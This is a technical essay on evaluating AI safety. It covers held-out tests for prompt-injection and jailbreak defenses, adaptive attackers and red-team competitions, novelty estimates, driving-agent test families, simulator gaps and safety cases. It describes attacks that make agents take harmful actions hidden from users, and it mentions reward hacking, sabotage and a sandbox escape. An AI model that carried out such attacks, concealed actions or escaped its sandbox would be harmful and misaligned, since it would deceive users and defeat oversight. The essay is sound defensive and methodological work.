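Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could pass the random test by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Recognizing the source doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a real mixture of both kinds.

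Leaving out a whole category instead of one dataset reduced accuracy on plain harmful requests from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and planted instructions, it reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the other datasets in those categories had barely helped. The categories that seem natural to an evaluator may not match the similarities that a defense relies on.

### Holding out an attack family

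To test a defense against a new attack family, developers train or tune it on some families, and an evaluator tests it on one they did not use. The evaluator usually repeats this with each family in turn. The result depends heavily on what counts as a family.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports nearly perfect transfer. Four attack families were held out one at a time, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. But each family comes from one published attack method, and all four methods are designed to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The detector may have learned to recognize that shared aim.

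*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a broader result. Its defense rejected 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and 96.6% after training on three attack families. The 96.4% average could hide a weakness against one kind of attack, but a defense that generally failed on jailbreaks would be unlikely to score that high. Defenses can therefore transfer to a new attack family, at least when the attacks are fixed and the underlying harmful request stays recognizable.

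Results from a single held-out family can still be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards with two automated attack programs. The first program got past one guard model in only 3% of attempts. The second succeeded in 19%, although it typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per task and the first tried 720. An evaluator who used only the first program would have picked this guard as the best safeguard and missed that it was also the most sensitive to the choice of attack.

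Selection leakage can affect even a family that developers never trained on. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) avoids this with a split by date. Its developers fixed their defense's prompts before four of the eleven test attacks existed, so results on those four could not have influenced the prompts. All four used images, while most of the earlier attacks used text, so the researchers also compared image attacks alone. Their main result held for eight of ten combinations of guard and target model. They also point out that holding out harmful requests, as many tests do, is not the same as holding out attacks, since a new request can be delivered through a familiar attack.

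### Attackers who adapt

HarmBench, released in 2024, gave researchers a shared set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defenses. Many later papers tested defenses on such requests using attacks other people had already written. But a real attacker can study the defense, watch how it responds and try something else. This process resembles adaptive reuse with the roles reversed, since the attacker adapts the test items to a fixed system.

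In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses this way, using automated searches and human red-teamers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For one model trained to ignore planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% on adaptive ones.

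These figures are close to worst-case because Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense and put no tight limit on computation. A rate of 96% means roughly that a determined attacker eventually succeeds in nearly every case, not that 96% of attempts in ordinary use would succeed. It still refutes the claim that a defense is robust, which the near-zero figures had seemed to support.

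He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller fall. For each defense on a small Qwen model, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On average across the defenses, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase may come from that selection, as with the nuPlan scenarios chosen because one planner had failed in them.

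An adaptive attacker also gets more attempts, which would raise its success rate even if it learned nothing. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the two effects in three scenarios by varying whether an attacking model could see its earlier attempts and the replies. With up to 15 attempts per contest, the model won 13 of 36 contests when it could see them and none of 36 when it could not. In their main experiment, with 21 scenarios and three defending models, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 attempts. The first-attempt rates were low partly because they had revised the scenarios so that successes could emerge over several rounds.

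A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defense against planted instructions and tests it with an automated attacker, but the attacker never received a useful signal about which of its attempts were better. The paper leaves these runs out of its robustness results and limits its claim to fixed attacks.

### A public competition

A competition brings in many attackers with different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model was which. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

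These rates are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of the risk in ordinary use. Success was easier because attackers could see the whole conversation and the organizers asked for extra filters to be switched off. Participants also divided their effort unevenly.

The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus, and participants may have adapted attacks from one model to another during the contest, which would exaggerate transfer. Still, the difference is large. Transfer also affects how an evaluator should count findings, because one attack that works on nine models may reveal a single shared weakness.

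Researchers have begun to test transfer directly for driving models too. In the contest described in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), teams first attacked models they knew, and 21 teams qualified for a second round against hidden models.

Most of the successful attacks stayed private after the 2026 prompt-injection competition. The organizers published the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while government institutes in Britain and the United States received everything. CAISI, the American institute, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier, larger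 contest in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. It similarly proposes a private leaderboard to prevent overfitting to known attacks.

Privacy keeps the attacks from the public and out of web data, but a developer that receives them can train its next model on the ones that beat its last model. Those attacks are then no longer held out for that developer, though they may be for a competitor that never received them.

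### The chance that the next success is new

Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the 2026 competition. That does not reveal whether participants were still discovering new kinds of attack or repeating old ones. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this question. Suppose a red team has recorded 400 successful attacks and sorted them into 60 classes, 12 of which contain only one attack. Then:

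chance that the next success is of a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once ÷ number of successes = 12 ÷ 400 = 3%

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. Turing had a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details.

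One way to justify it is to imagine that the team waits for one more success and then shuffles all 401. If they are independent draws from the same source, any of them could equally well have come last. The last one is of a new class exactly when no other attack shares its class. The chance of this is the expected share of such one-off attacks among the 401, and the share among the first 400 is a good approximation. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language-model training, gives the identity behind this argument:

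expected one-offs in *n* + 1 draws ÷ (*n* + 1) = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the probability that a draw belongs to a given class, and the sum covers all classes, including those nobody has found. The factor (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that the class is missing from the first *n* draws, and multiplying by *p* gives the chance that it first appears on the next draw. The right-hand side is therefore the chance that the next draw belongs to a new class.

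With 400 successes the estimate is rough. Another sample of that size might easily have had 8 or 16 one-offs, which would give 2% or 4%. A formal guarantee is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound that holds whatever the classes and their probabilities are:

error ≤ 1 ÷ *N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ γ) ÷ *N*), with a probability of at least 1 − γ

For *N* = 400 and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 26 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out only a chance above about 29%.

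The 3% also has a narrow meaning. It refers to the next success, not the next attempt, and takes no account of how much harm an attack of a new class would do. It depends on three assumptions:

1. The successes are independent of each other.
2. The next success comes from the same source as the first 400, with the same people, tools, incentives and target system.
3. The team sorts attacks into classes by a consistent and sensible rule.

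Competitions violate the first assumption. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and in four of the groups a single participant had written every attack. The largest group had 63 attacks. Suppose 200 of the red team's 400 successes were one person's copies of a single attack, in a class that others had also found. Counting those copies as one success doubles the estimate to 12 ÷ 201, or 6%.

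A new team or tool breaks the second assumption. If half of a new team's successes fall outside the 60 known classes, its first success has a 50% chance of being new, and the old team's 400 successes could not have revealed this. Different attackers do find different failures. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, both attack programs beat the guard in only three of the 64 attempts in which at least one did.

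Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted two inputs as the same only if they were identical. No two of the 108 successes were identical, so the figure measures the number of successes, not the number of classes. The three attackers also had three times as many contests as the single attacker.

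Incentives affect the estimate even if the people and tools stay the same. The 2025 competition gave prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. Rewarding every success encourages people to reuse an attack that works, which lowers the estimate. A prize for each new class would probably raise it by encouraging people to try other attacks.

The estimate also stops applying once developers fix the system. If they close all 60 known classes, any further success must come from a new class, so the chance that a success is new rises from 3% to 100%. Successes should then be much rarer, but the old estimate can't be used to predict how rare.

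The third assumption is the easiest to manipulate, often by accident. Dziemian and colleagues grouped more than 150,000 descriptions of attack strategies into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced these to 27 strategies. A team that stopped at 1,000 classes would probably have counted many more one-offs than a team that went on to 27, and so reached a higher estimate from the same attacks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes its own figures as upper bounds on novelty because sorting by surface form keeps paraphrases apart and inflates the number of one-offs. A red team can guard against this by writing down its sorting rule before it counts, and by reporting the estimate for both coarse and fine classes.

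### Training on the findings

Once developers train on a red-team finding, it becomes a regression test, which checks that a repaired fault has not returned. The test is worth running after every change to the model, but passing it no longer shows that safety behavior transfers, and passing new wordings of the same attack is only slightly better evidence.

Developers still have a strong reason to train on red-team findings. If they leave a known weakness open to preserve a clean test, they expose users to an attack that someone has already found. Known attacks take little effort to repeat. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and in 12% on other models.

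Training on varied findings can also improve resistance to attack families that the developers left out of training. *DARWIN* (2026) trained a guard model against a growing collection of attack strategies. Attacks from the excluded families got past the guard 54% of the time when the collection held 50 strategies, and 26% when it held 200. When the collection stayed fixed at 50, the rate fell only to 49%. Likewise, He and colleagues rewarded their simulated attacker for variety when they generated training data. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time on average, and none exceeded 10%. Nasr and colleagues had found that training on fixed collections of attacks gave little protection, so varying the attacks and continuing to search for new ones probably matter more than the number of examples.

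A developer can use red-team findings for both training and testing by dividing them by family. With six families, it could train on five, test on the sixth, and then train on the sixth as well before release. The released model is probably somewhat safer than the tested one, but the test result applies only to the earlier version. Measuring the released model's transfer to a new family would require a seventh.

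## From the families tested to the conditions that were not

The last premise of a transfer claim is that the tested conditions represent the ones the claim is about. Suppose a company wants to claim that its driving agent is safe in untested kinds of situations. Its evidence comes from a few environment families, such as blocked roads or animals in the lane, with many simulated drives in each. More drives in those families would provide little evidence about a new family, because the sample size for a claim about new families is the number of families tested, not the number of drives.

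### Counting families instead of episodes

Suppose the company draws *J* families at random from all those the claim covers, runs *m* episodes (single test drives) in each, and averages the failure rate. The variance of that average is:

variance = σ_b² ÷ *J* + σ_w² ÷ (*J* × *m*)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the true failure rates between families, and σ_w² is the average variance of single episodes within a family. The first term comes from which families the company happened to draw, and running more episodes does not reduce it.

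Take ten families with 100 episodes each, an average failure rate of 5% and a between-family standard deviation of 10 points. An episode either fails or doesn't, so the total variance of one episode is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Of this, 0.1² = 0.01 lies between families, which leaves 0.0375 within them. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

standard error = √(0.01 ÷ 10 + 0.0375 ÷ 1,000) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

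The 1,000 episodes carry about as much information as 46 independent episodes. An evaluator who treated them all as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.0475 ÷ 1,000), or 0.7 points, instead of 3.22. Running 10,000 episodes per family, or 100,000 in all, lowers the standard error only to 3.16 points. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 100 families lowers it to 1.2.

A spread of 10 points around an average of 5% would arise if the agent never failed in four-fifths of the families and failed in a quarter of the episodes in the rest. Ten families chosen at random would then all be free of failures 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The company would see 1,000 clean episodes, and the usual calculation for independent episodes would put the failure rate below 0.3% when it is really 5%. The variance formula would not reveal the error, because the company has to estimate σ_b from the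 same ten families, and that estimate would be zero.

### What 20 clean families rule out

A perfect result needs a different calculation. Let *q* be the share of families that contain a detectable failure, meaning one that the test would reveal. The chance that *J* random families all come out clean is (1 − *q*)^*J*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on *q*:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*J*), or roughly 3 ÷ *J* when *J* is large

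For 20 clean families the limit is 14%, so the agent could still fail in about one family out of seven. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 clean families, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite has three families of scenarios, so the limit would be 63% if all three were clean, even if someone had drawn them at random.

The more episodes the test runs in each family, the rarer the failures it is likely to detect. With 100 episodes in a family, it has a 95% chance of revealing a failure rate of 3%, a 63% chance for a rate of 1%, and only a 10% chance for a rate of 0.1%. Even if every family had a failure rate of 0.1%, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no failures in all 2,000 episodes, so a clean result puts no useful limit on the share of families with failures that rare. More episodes per family would make rare failures easier to detect, but they would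 not lower the 14% upper limit on the share of families with detectable failures, which depends on the number of families tested.

### Families invented by one team

These calculations assume that the company draws its families at random. Some guarantees need only the weaker assumption that the families are exchangeable, meaning that before anyone sees the results, every order of those results is equally likely. The untested family could then just as well have been one of the tested ones.

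Suppose a company tests 20 families and deploys its agent in a 21st only if it finds no failures in the 20. The agent is deployed in a family that contains a failure only when exactly one of the 21 families contains a failure and that family comes last. If the families are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. But the 4.8% is a share of all companies that follow the rule, including those that found a failure and stopped. Among the companies that go ahead, the share that meet a failure in the 21st family can be higher. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out a similar limit in conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on exchangeability. Its standard guarantees generally hold across test cases, not for each scenario.

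Test families chosen by one team rarely meet the exchangeability assumption. The team tests situations that its members can think of and its simulator can represent, while the next family the agent meets comes from real driving. If nobody thought of a police officer who overrules a green light, that situation is probably missing from the training data as well as the tests, so the agent is likely to do worse there than in the tested families. A red team creates the opposite bias by picking situations where it expects failures. A company can restore exchangeability by drawing its test families at random from a written catalogue, but the result then applies only to the rest of the catalogue.

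Lambertenghi and colleagues add that results are not independent evidence when the tests share modeling errors. If 30% of the between-family variance comes from one team's habits and simulator, which affect all its families alike, the variance formula gives a standard error of 6.1 points for ten families instead of 3.2. With 1,000 families from the same team, it would still be 5.5 points, because adding families does not average out the shared effects.

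### How well one alignment test predicts another

We could learn much more from testing a few families if safe behavior in different families had a common source. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for one in the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. For each of the 528 pairs of evaluations, they computed a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two evaluations rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

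The average correlation was 0.107. To see what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the resulting averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The scores are therefore related, but an evaluator can usually infer very little about a model's score on one test from its score on another.

They also used principal component analysis. The first component, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, explained 28.2% of the variance in scores. Shuffled scores gave 15.3% to 20.8%, so much of the 28.2% would appear even if the tests had nothing in common.

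In the analysis most relevant to a transfer claim, the researchers left out one test at a time and predicted the models' ranking on it from the first component of the other tests. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.288, and it fell to 0.165 after they removed the part of the scores related to general capability. Both are above the chance range, which ends at about 0.10. Still, a correlation of 0.288 accounts for only about 8% of the variance in ranks.

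Tests of the same behavior did not always give similar results. Scores on two tests of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) were strongly correlated, but scores on EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks were not, although both measure reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). An evaluator cannot assume that results from one test of reward hacking will hold on others.

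The true relationship could be stronger or weaker than these figures indicate. All 13 models come from one company and had broadly similar training, and both this narrow range and noise in the tests tend to lower correlations. But newer models may do better on many tests because developers fixed each failure separately, which would produce correlations without any common disposition. Several of the models are also close relatives, so shuffling their scores as if they were unrelated probably understates how large a correlation could arise by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set of models.

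Even a strong correlation would not establish that a model is safe in a new family, because the two rankings could match perfectly even if every model failed the second test badly. The correlation could also be zero if every model passed both tests with almost the same score. The same team's training experiments are better evidence of a common source, because rewarding good behavior in health conversations alone improved results on tests about other subjects.

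Some tests predict each other well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods between two driving benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In NAVSIM, an open-loop test, the car's actions do not change what happens next, while in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, they do. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and a reference path, was a much worse predictor. In a separate comparison, its correlation with driving scores from a different CARLA test protocol was −0.36, which was not statistically significant. So an evaluator can sometimes use one test to predict how systems will rank on another, but only after checking that pair of measures on similar systems.

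### Arguing from mechanism

A company can also generalize beyond the conditions it sampled by explaining why the safe behavior should carry over. It identifies the mechanism that produces the behavior, confirms by experiment that the mechanism does so, and then argues that the new condition leaves the mechanism intact.

Suppose the driving agent has a separate braking system that stops the car for anything its laser scanner detects in its path. Engineers can measure which materials the scanner detects and how quickly the brakes respond. They can then argue that the car will stop for a deer, although no test included one. They can use the same reasoning to identify conditions where the car might not stop, such as thick fog that blinds the scanner or a hole in the road that it does not detect. A failure rate averaged over ten families would not reveal either problem.

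Learned behavior is harder to explain in this way. Jagadeesh and colleagues hypothesize a few general traits, and their training results support this, but they did not identify anything inside the model that corresponds to such a trait. Without that, it is hard to predict which new conditions would leave the trait intact.

A plausible mechanism can also be wrong. In Fail2Drive, PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones at construction sites, even though it receives exact object positions and an engineer might have expected it to steer around any site. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that models can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, and cite the CoinRun agent as an example. An argument from mechanism therefore needs experiments that distinguish the right reasons from the wrong ones.

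Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that timing, correlated errors and feedback between components can cause failures that tests of single components miss. For example, a planner that passes its tests when given perfect information about nearby cars may fail when the camera loses one of them for half a second. If the driving system is one large network, engineers may not have separate components to test.

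### Limiting where the system operates

The alternative is to claim safety under fewer conditions. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of specific conditions in which it is meant to operate. A company might claim that its system is safe in one town, in dry weather, by daylight and at up to 50 km/h, and build the car so that it will not drive itself under any other conditions. The company then needs no evidence about snow, as long as that restriction works.

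This approach is now part of international rules. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the safety case must cover the hazards, how the manufacturer reduces them, and whether it has tested the system enough for its intended scope. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the evidence must include simulated, track and road tests, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release. It also reports that the Japanese co-chair of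 the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Limiting deployment to a domain leaves the sampling problem inside it. Operational design domains typically restrict places, weather and speeds, but even in dry weather at 40 km/h, a child can run out from between parked vans or a police officer can overrule a traffic light. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that a clear domain helps in interpreting test coverage, but that coverage alone does not support an estimate of risk. The company also needs to know how often each situation occurs, how it chose its tests, and how far the simulator differs from the road.

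The limit can also fail. If the company knows nothing about how its agent behaves outside the domain, it has to assume the worst there:

overall failure rate ≤ failure rate inside the domain + share of drives that leave it

If one drive in 200 runs into snow before the car detects it, the company cannot guarantee an overall failure rate below 0.5%, however well the agent drives in dry weather. The snow detector then needs its own held-out tests, for example with kinds of snowfall its developers did not use.

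A safety case also goes out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that retraining the agent or replacing a sensor can undermine earlier evidence for some claims and leave it valid for others. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

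### From the simulator to the road

Much of the evidence in a driving safety case comes from simulators, so the manufacturer also has to infer from simulated conditions how the vehicle will behave in real ones. A proposed amendment from two weeks before the UN vote, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

A driving simulator can give false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, or a false alarm, when the reverse happens. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. The studies most often measured sensor data and perception. More realistic camera images may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error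 can turn a pass into a failure when the car barely stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that run the same scenarios in both settings and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an early experiment of this kind, tested scenarios in simulation and then on a track. Two scenarios that had failed in simulation led to unsafe behavior in five of eight track runs, including one collision. Scenarios that had been safe or marginally safe in simulation were safe in 93.3% of track runs. In one of them, however, the car came within 1.94 meters of danger, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation. The eight runs cover only two scenarios, so they provide little evidence of how often other simulated failures would recur on a track.

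Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, found much closer agreement. They compared real drives with reconstructions of the same drives in an advanced simulator, using 138 events at intersections and 75 on curved roads. Two measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the center of the lane, had correlations above 0.9 between simulator and road. The researchers then used additional simulated events to make the road estimate more precise:

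estimate = road average + β × (simulator average over additional events − simulator average over paired events)

The factor β depends mainly on how closely the two measurements are related. If the additional simulated events were easier than the paired ones, for example, the formula adjusts the road average accordingly. With *n* paired events, *k* additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the best choice of β multiplies the variance by:

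1 − ρ² × *k* ÷ (*k* + *n*)

For estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real events and 781 additional simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real events alone would have. This gain depends heavily on the simulator. For a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulated runs reduced the variance by about 0.3%.

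The driving result is good evidence about average distances in reconstructed scenes, but not about collisions or new families. Luo and colleagues assume that all events are drawn at random from the conditions of interest, and they acknowledge that averages can miss rare dangers. A company has no paired events for a situation it has never met on the road, so it cannot know whether the correlation holds there.

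Two simulators can disagree about failures even when they usually agree overall. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios in a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all the matches were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. If failures were rare, a simulator that passed every scenario could also agree often with another simulator.

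In a test where another car cuts into the lane, six searches using only the fast simulator ran an average of about 610 scenarios each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches of the same length using the detailed simulator ran an average of 320 scenarios and found an average of 129 failures. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the fast simulator when it predicted agreement. When they reran a sample of the fast simulator's passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a highway test. No scenario was tested on a real road, so the detailed simulator could be wrong too, but the comparison shows that a pass can depend on what a simulator leaves out.

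### Safety cases for language models

Anthropic has written similar arguments about its language models. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report draws mainly on evidence about Claude Opus 4 and lists the conditions under which the same argument would cover a later model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met these conditions. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from both models was low and expected this to hold for other models within the stated scope.

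The scope limits which models the argument covers, so Anthropic cannot apply the conclusion to every future model. Unlike a driving domain, it does not restrict the situations in which a model can be used, so users can still put a covered model into situations that nobody tested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, combines an argument from mechanism with the results of an alignment assessment. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers have found it to produce subtly misaligned models on purpose. It can support a claim about untested situations if the new model resembles the earlier ones and its training had similar incentives. A new training method would weaken the argument, even if the model's test scores stayed the same, because it could change both.

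The next edition appeared in August 2026. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous content, and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

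Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so for those months its assessment relied on a protection that was partly missing. Developers can restrict a model's tools, permissions and users, and filter its conversations, but any of these safeguards can fail too, as the sandbox escape in July 2026 showed. A safety case that depends on them therefore needs regular checks that they are on and working, in addition to tests of the model.

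## How to choose, seal and retire held-out conditions

Evaluators can't make a condition unseen again after it leaks, so they have to protect it from the start. The table gives a working procedure, with the problem each step prevents and the drawback of taking it.

| Step | Leak or error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the transfer claim | Narrowing the claim later to fit what the system passed | A failure counts against the original claim |
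| 2. List the dimensions of shift | A test that differs from training only in irrelevant ways | Needs people who know the training data well |
| 3. Have outsiders choose the conditions, or draw them at random | Developers picking conditions that suit their system | Outsiders may choose badly; a draw covers only what is on the list |
| 4. Check solvability and realism | Unavoidable failures; passes due to recognizing a test | More people see the conditions |
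| 5. Fix the metrics and pass mark | Choosing the most flattering measure afterwards | A poor measure has to stay |
| 6. Seal the set | Test content reaching developers or training data | Outsiders cannot find errors in it |
| 7. Limit queries and feedback | Overfitting to the sample; much selection leakage | Developers learn little about why the system failed |
| 8. Log every access | Unreported attempts | Needs an independent record keeper |
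| 9. Report the result and the log | Readers mistaking the best of many results for the only one | Reveals something about the test |
| 10. Retire or replace the set | Relying on a set that is no longer unseen | New conditions; a break in the series of scores |

Developers also need conditions they can inspect freely to find out why a system fails. These development conditions should come from different environment families than the sealed ones. Otherwise, developers who practice on the development conditions are also practicing for the sealed ones.

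### Drawing the conditions

Suppose the company claims that its driving agent is safe in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, in kinds of situations the agent has not met. An outside institute writes a catalogue of 300 such kinds, called environment families. The institute varies the road users, obstacles, signals and road layouts, and pays special attention to anything that always accompanied the right behavior in training, such as the cones at construction sites.

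The institute then assigns 100 families at random to development and puts the other 200 off limits. From those 200, it secretly draws 60 at random for the test. If nine of the 200 contained a failure the test could detect, there would be only a 3.7% chance of drawing 60 that show no failures. So if all 60 show no failures, the institute can claim with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 200 contain such a failure.

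The developers know which 200 families are off-limits, but not which 60 of them the agent will face. This lets them keep the test conditions out of the training data without learning exactly what the test contains. With no ban, they may add drives that include a police officer's signals because they don't know those signals are in the test. A ban on only the tested families would reveal the test. The ban has to cover hand-written code as well as training data, and someone outside the team has to search the data for violations.

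Checking that held-out conditions are solvable and realistic can also expose the new agent to them before the test. The institute should run these checks with a human driver, a rule-based expert or an older agent, so that the new agent first encounters the conditions in the test. The pass mark should account for progress as well as collisions.

### Sealing the set

The institute seals the set by storing the conditions, scoring code and pass mark where no developer can read them. It can also add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that makes a leaked copy easy to find in training data.

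A published hash lets outsiders check later that nobody changed the set. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. The institute publishes the hash before the test and the file after it retires the set. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the institute did not swap a condition or change the pass mark. The file should include a long random number. Without one, somebody who had narrowed the contents down to a few possibilities could hash each one and see which matched the published hash.

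Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, but it proves only that the file hasn't changed, not that the developers never saw it. An institute could publish ten hashes and later open only the most convenient file, so readers need to know how many files it sealed.

### Counting the queries

The Ladder and Thresholdout limit feedback by formula. A simpler rule is to tell developers only whether a version passed and to allow a fixed number of tests, which makes it easy to calculate how much reusing the sample widens the margin of error. The first version cannot depend on any result, the second can take two forms depending on whether the first passed, and the third can take four. Three tests therefore involve at most seven possible versions. With 1,000 independent drives, the union bound gives a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points for all seven, compared with 4.3 for a single test. Ten tests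 involve at most 1,023 possible versions, which raises the margin to 7.3 points.

Releasing a small, limited number of pass-or-fail answers does little harm to the held-out sample, but it still permits some selection leakage if a company submits versions until one passes. To let readers allow for this, a log should record each version tested, the date, the answer returned, any runs stopped early and everyone who opened the held-out file. If the company keeps the log itself, readers have to trust the company not to leave anything out.

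### A generator that enforces the split

Software can enforce part of the procedure. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small language model for a security task on Linux computers. Ten generator families produced the practice computers and randomized details such as usernames, passwords and file locations. The generator's training and development-test profiles drew details from separate pools. In one family, the training pool contained 24 programs and the development pool contained three others. A later audit found no overlap between the pools.

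The team chose the reward, training format, settings and saved version using only generated data, and kept a fixed benchmark of 12 scenarios for the final test. Rules in the generator excluded the benchmark's programs, passwords and file paths, and a scan rejected any training example that contained one.

Separate pools guarantee new details but not a new kind of problem. Ten of the 12 benchmark scenarios belong to families that the generator covers. The team deliberately withheld one family, and they treat only the scenario from that family as a test across families. They also used the benchmark's contents to write the exclusion rules and chose most of the ten families to match its classes, so the seal covered training and selection but not the design of the training data.

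### Hidden prompts and hidden puzzles

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that covers 12 categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, outside suppliers helped generate more than twice as many prompts as the test needed. MLCommons then split them into a public Practice Test and a hidden Official Test, each with 12,000 prompts per language. Developers can run the practice prompts with an open-source grader or with the private grader that also scores the Official Test. MLCommons administers the Official Test itself.

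This arrangement keeps the official prompts away from developers and makes the test large enough for precise scores. But both halves come from one pool, so the official test is close to a random hold-out. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with a half-public benchmark, training on rewritten items from one half raised scores on the other, which could happen here too. Access to the private grader also lets developers adjust a model to how that grader scores. A good official score is stronger evidence about new prompts of the kinds in the pool than about other kinds of request.

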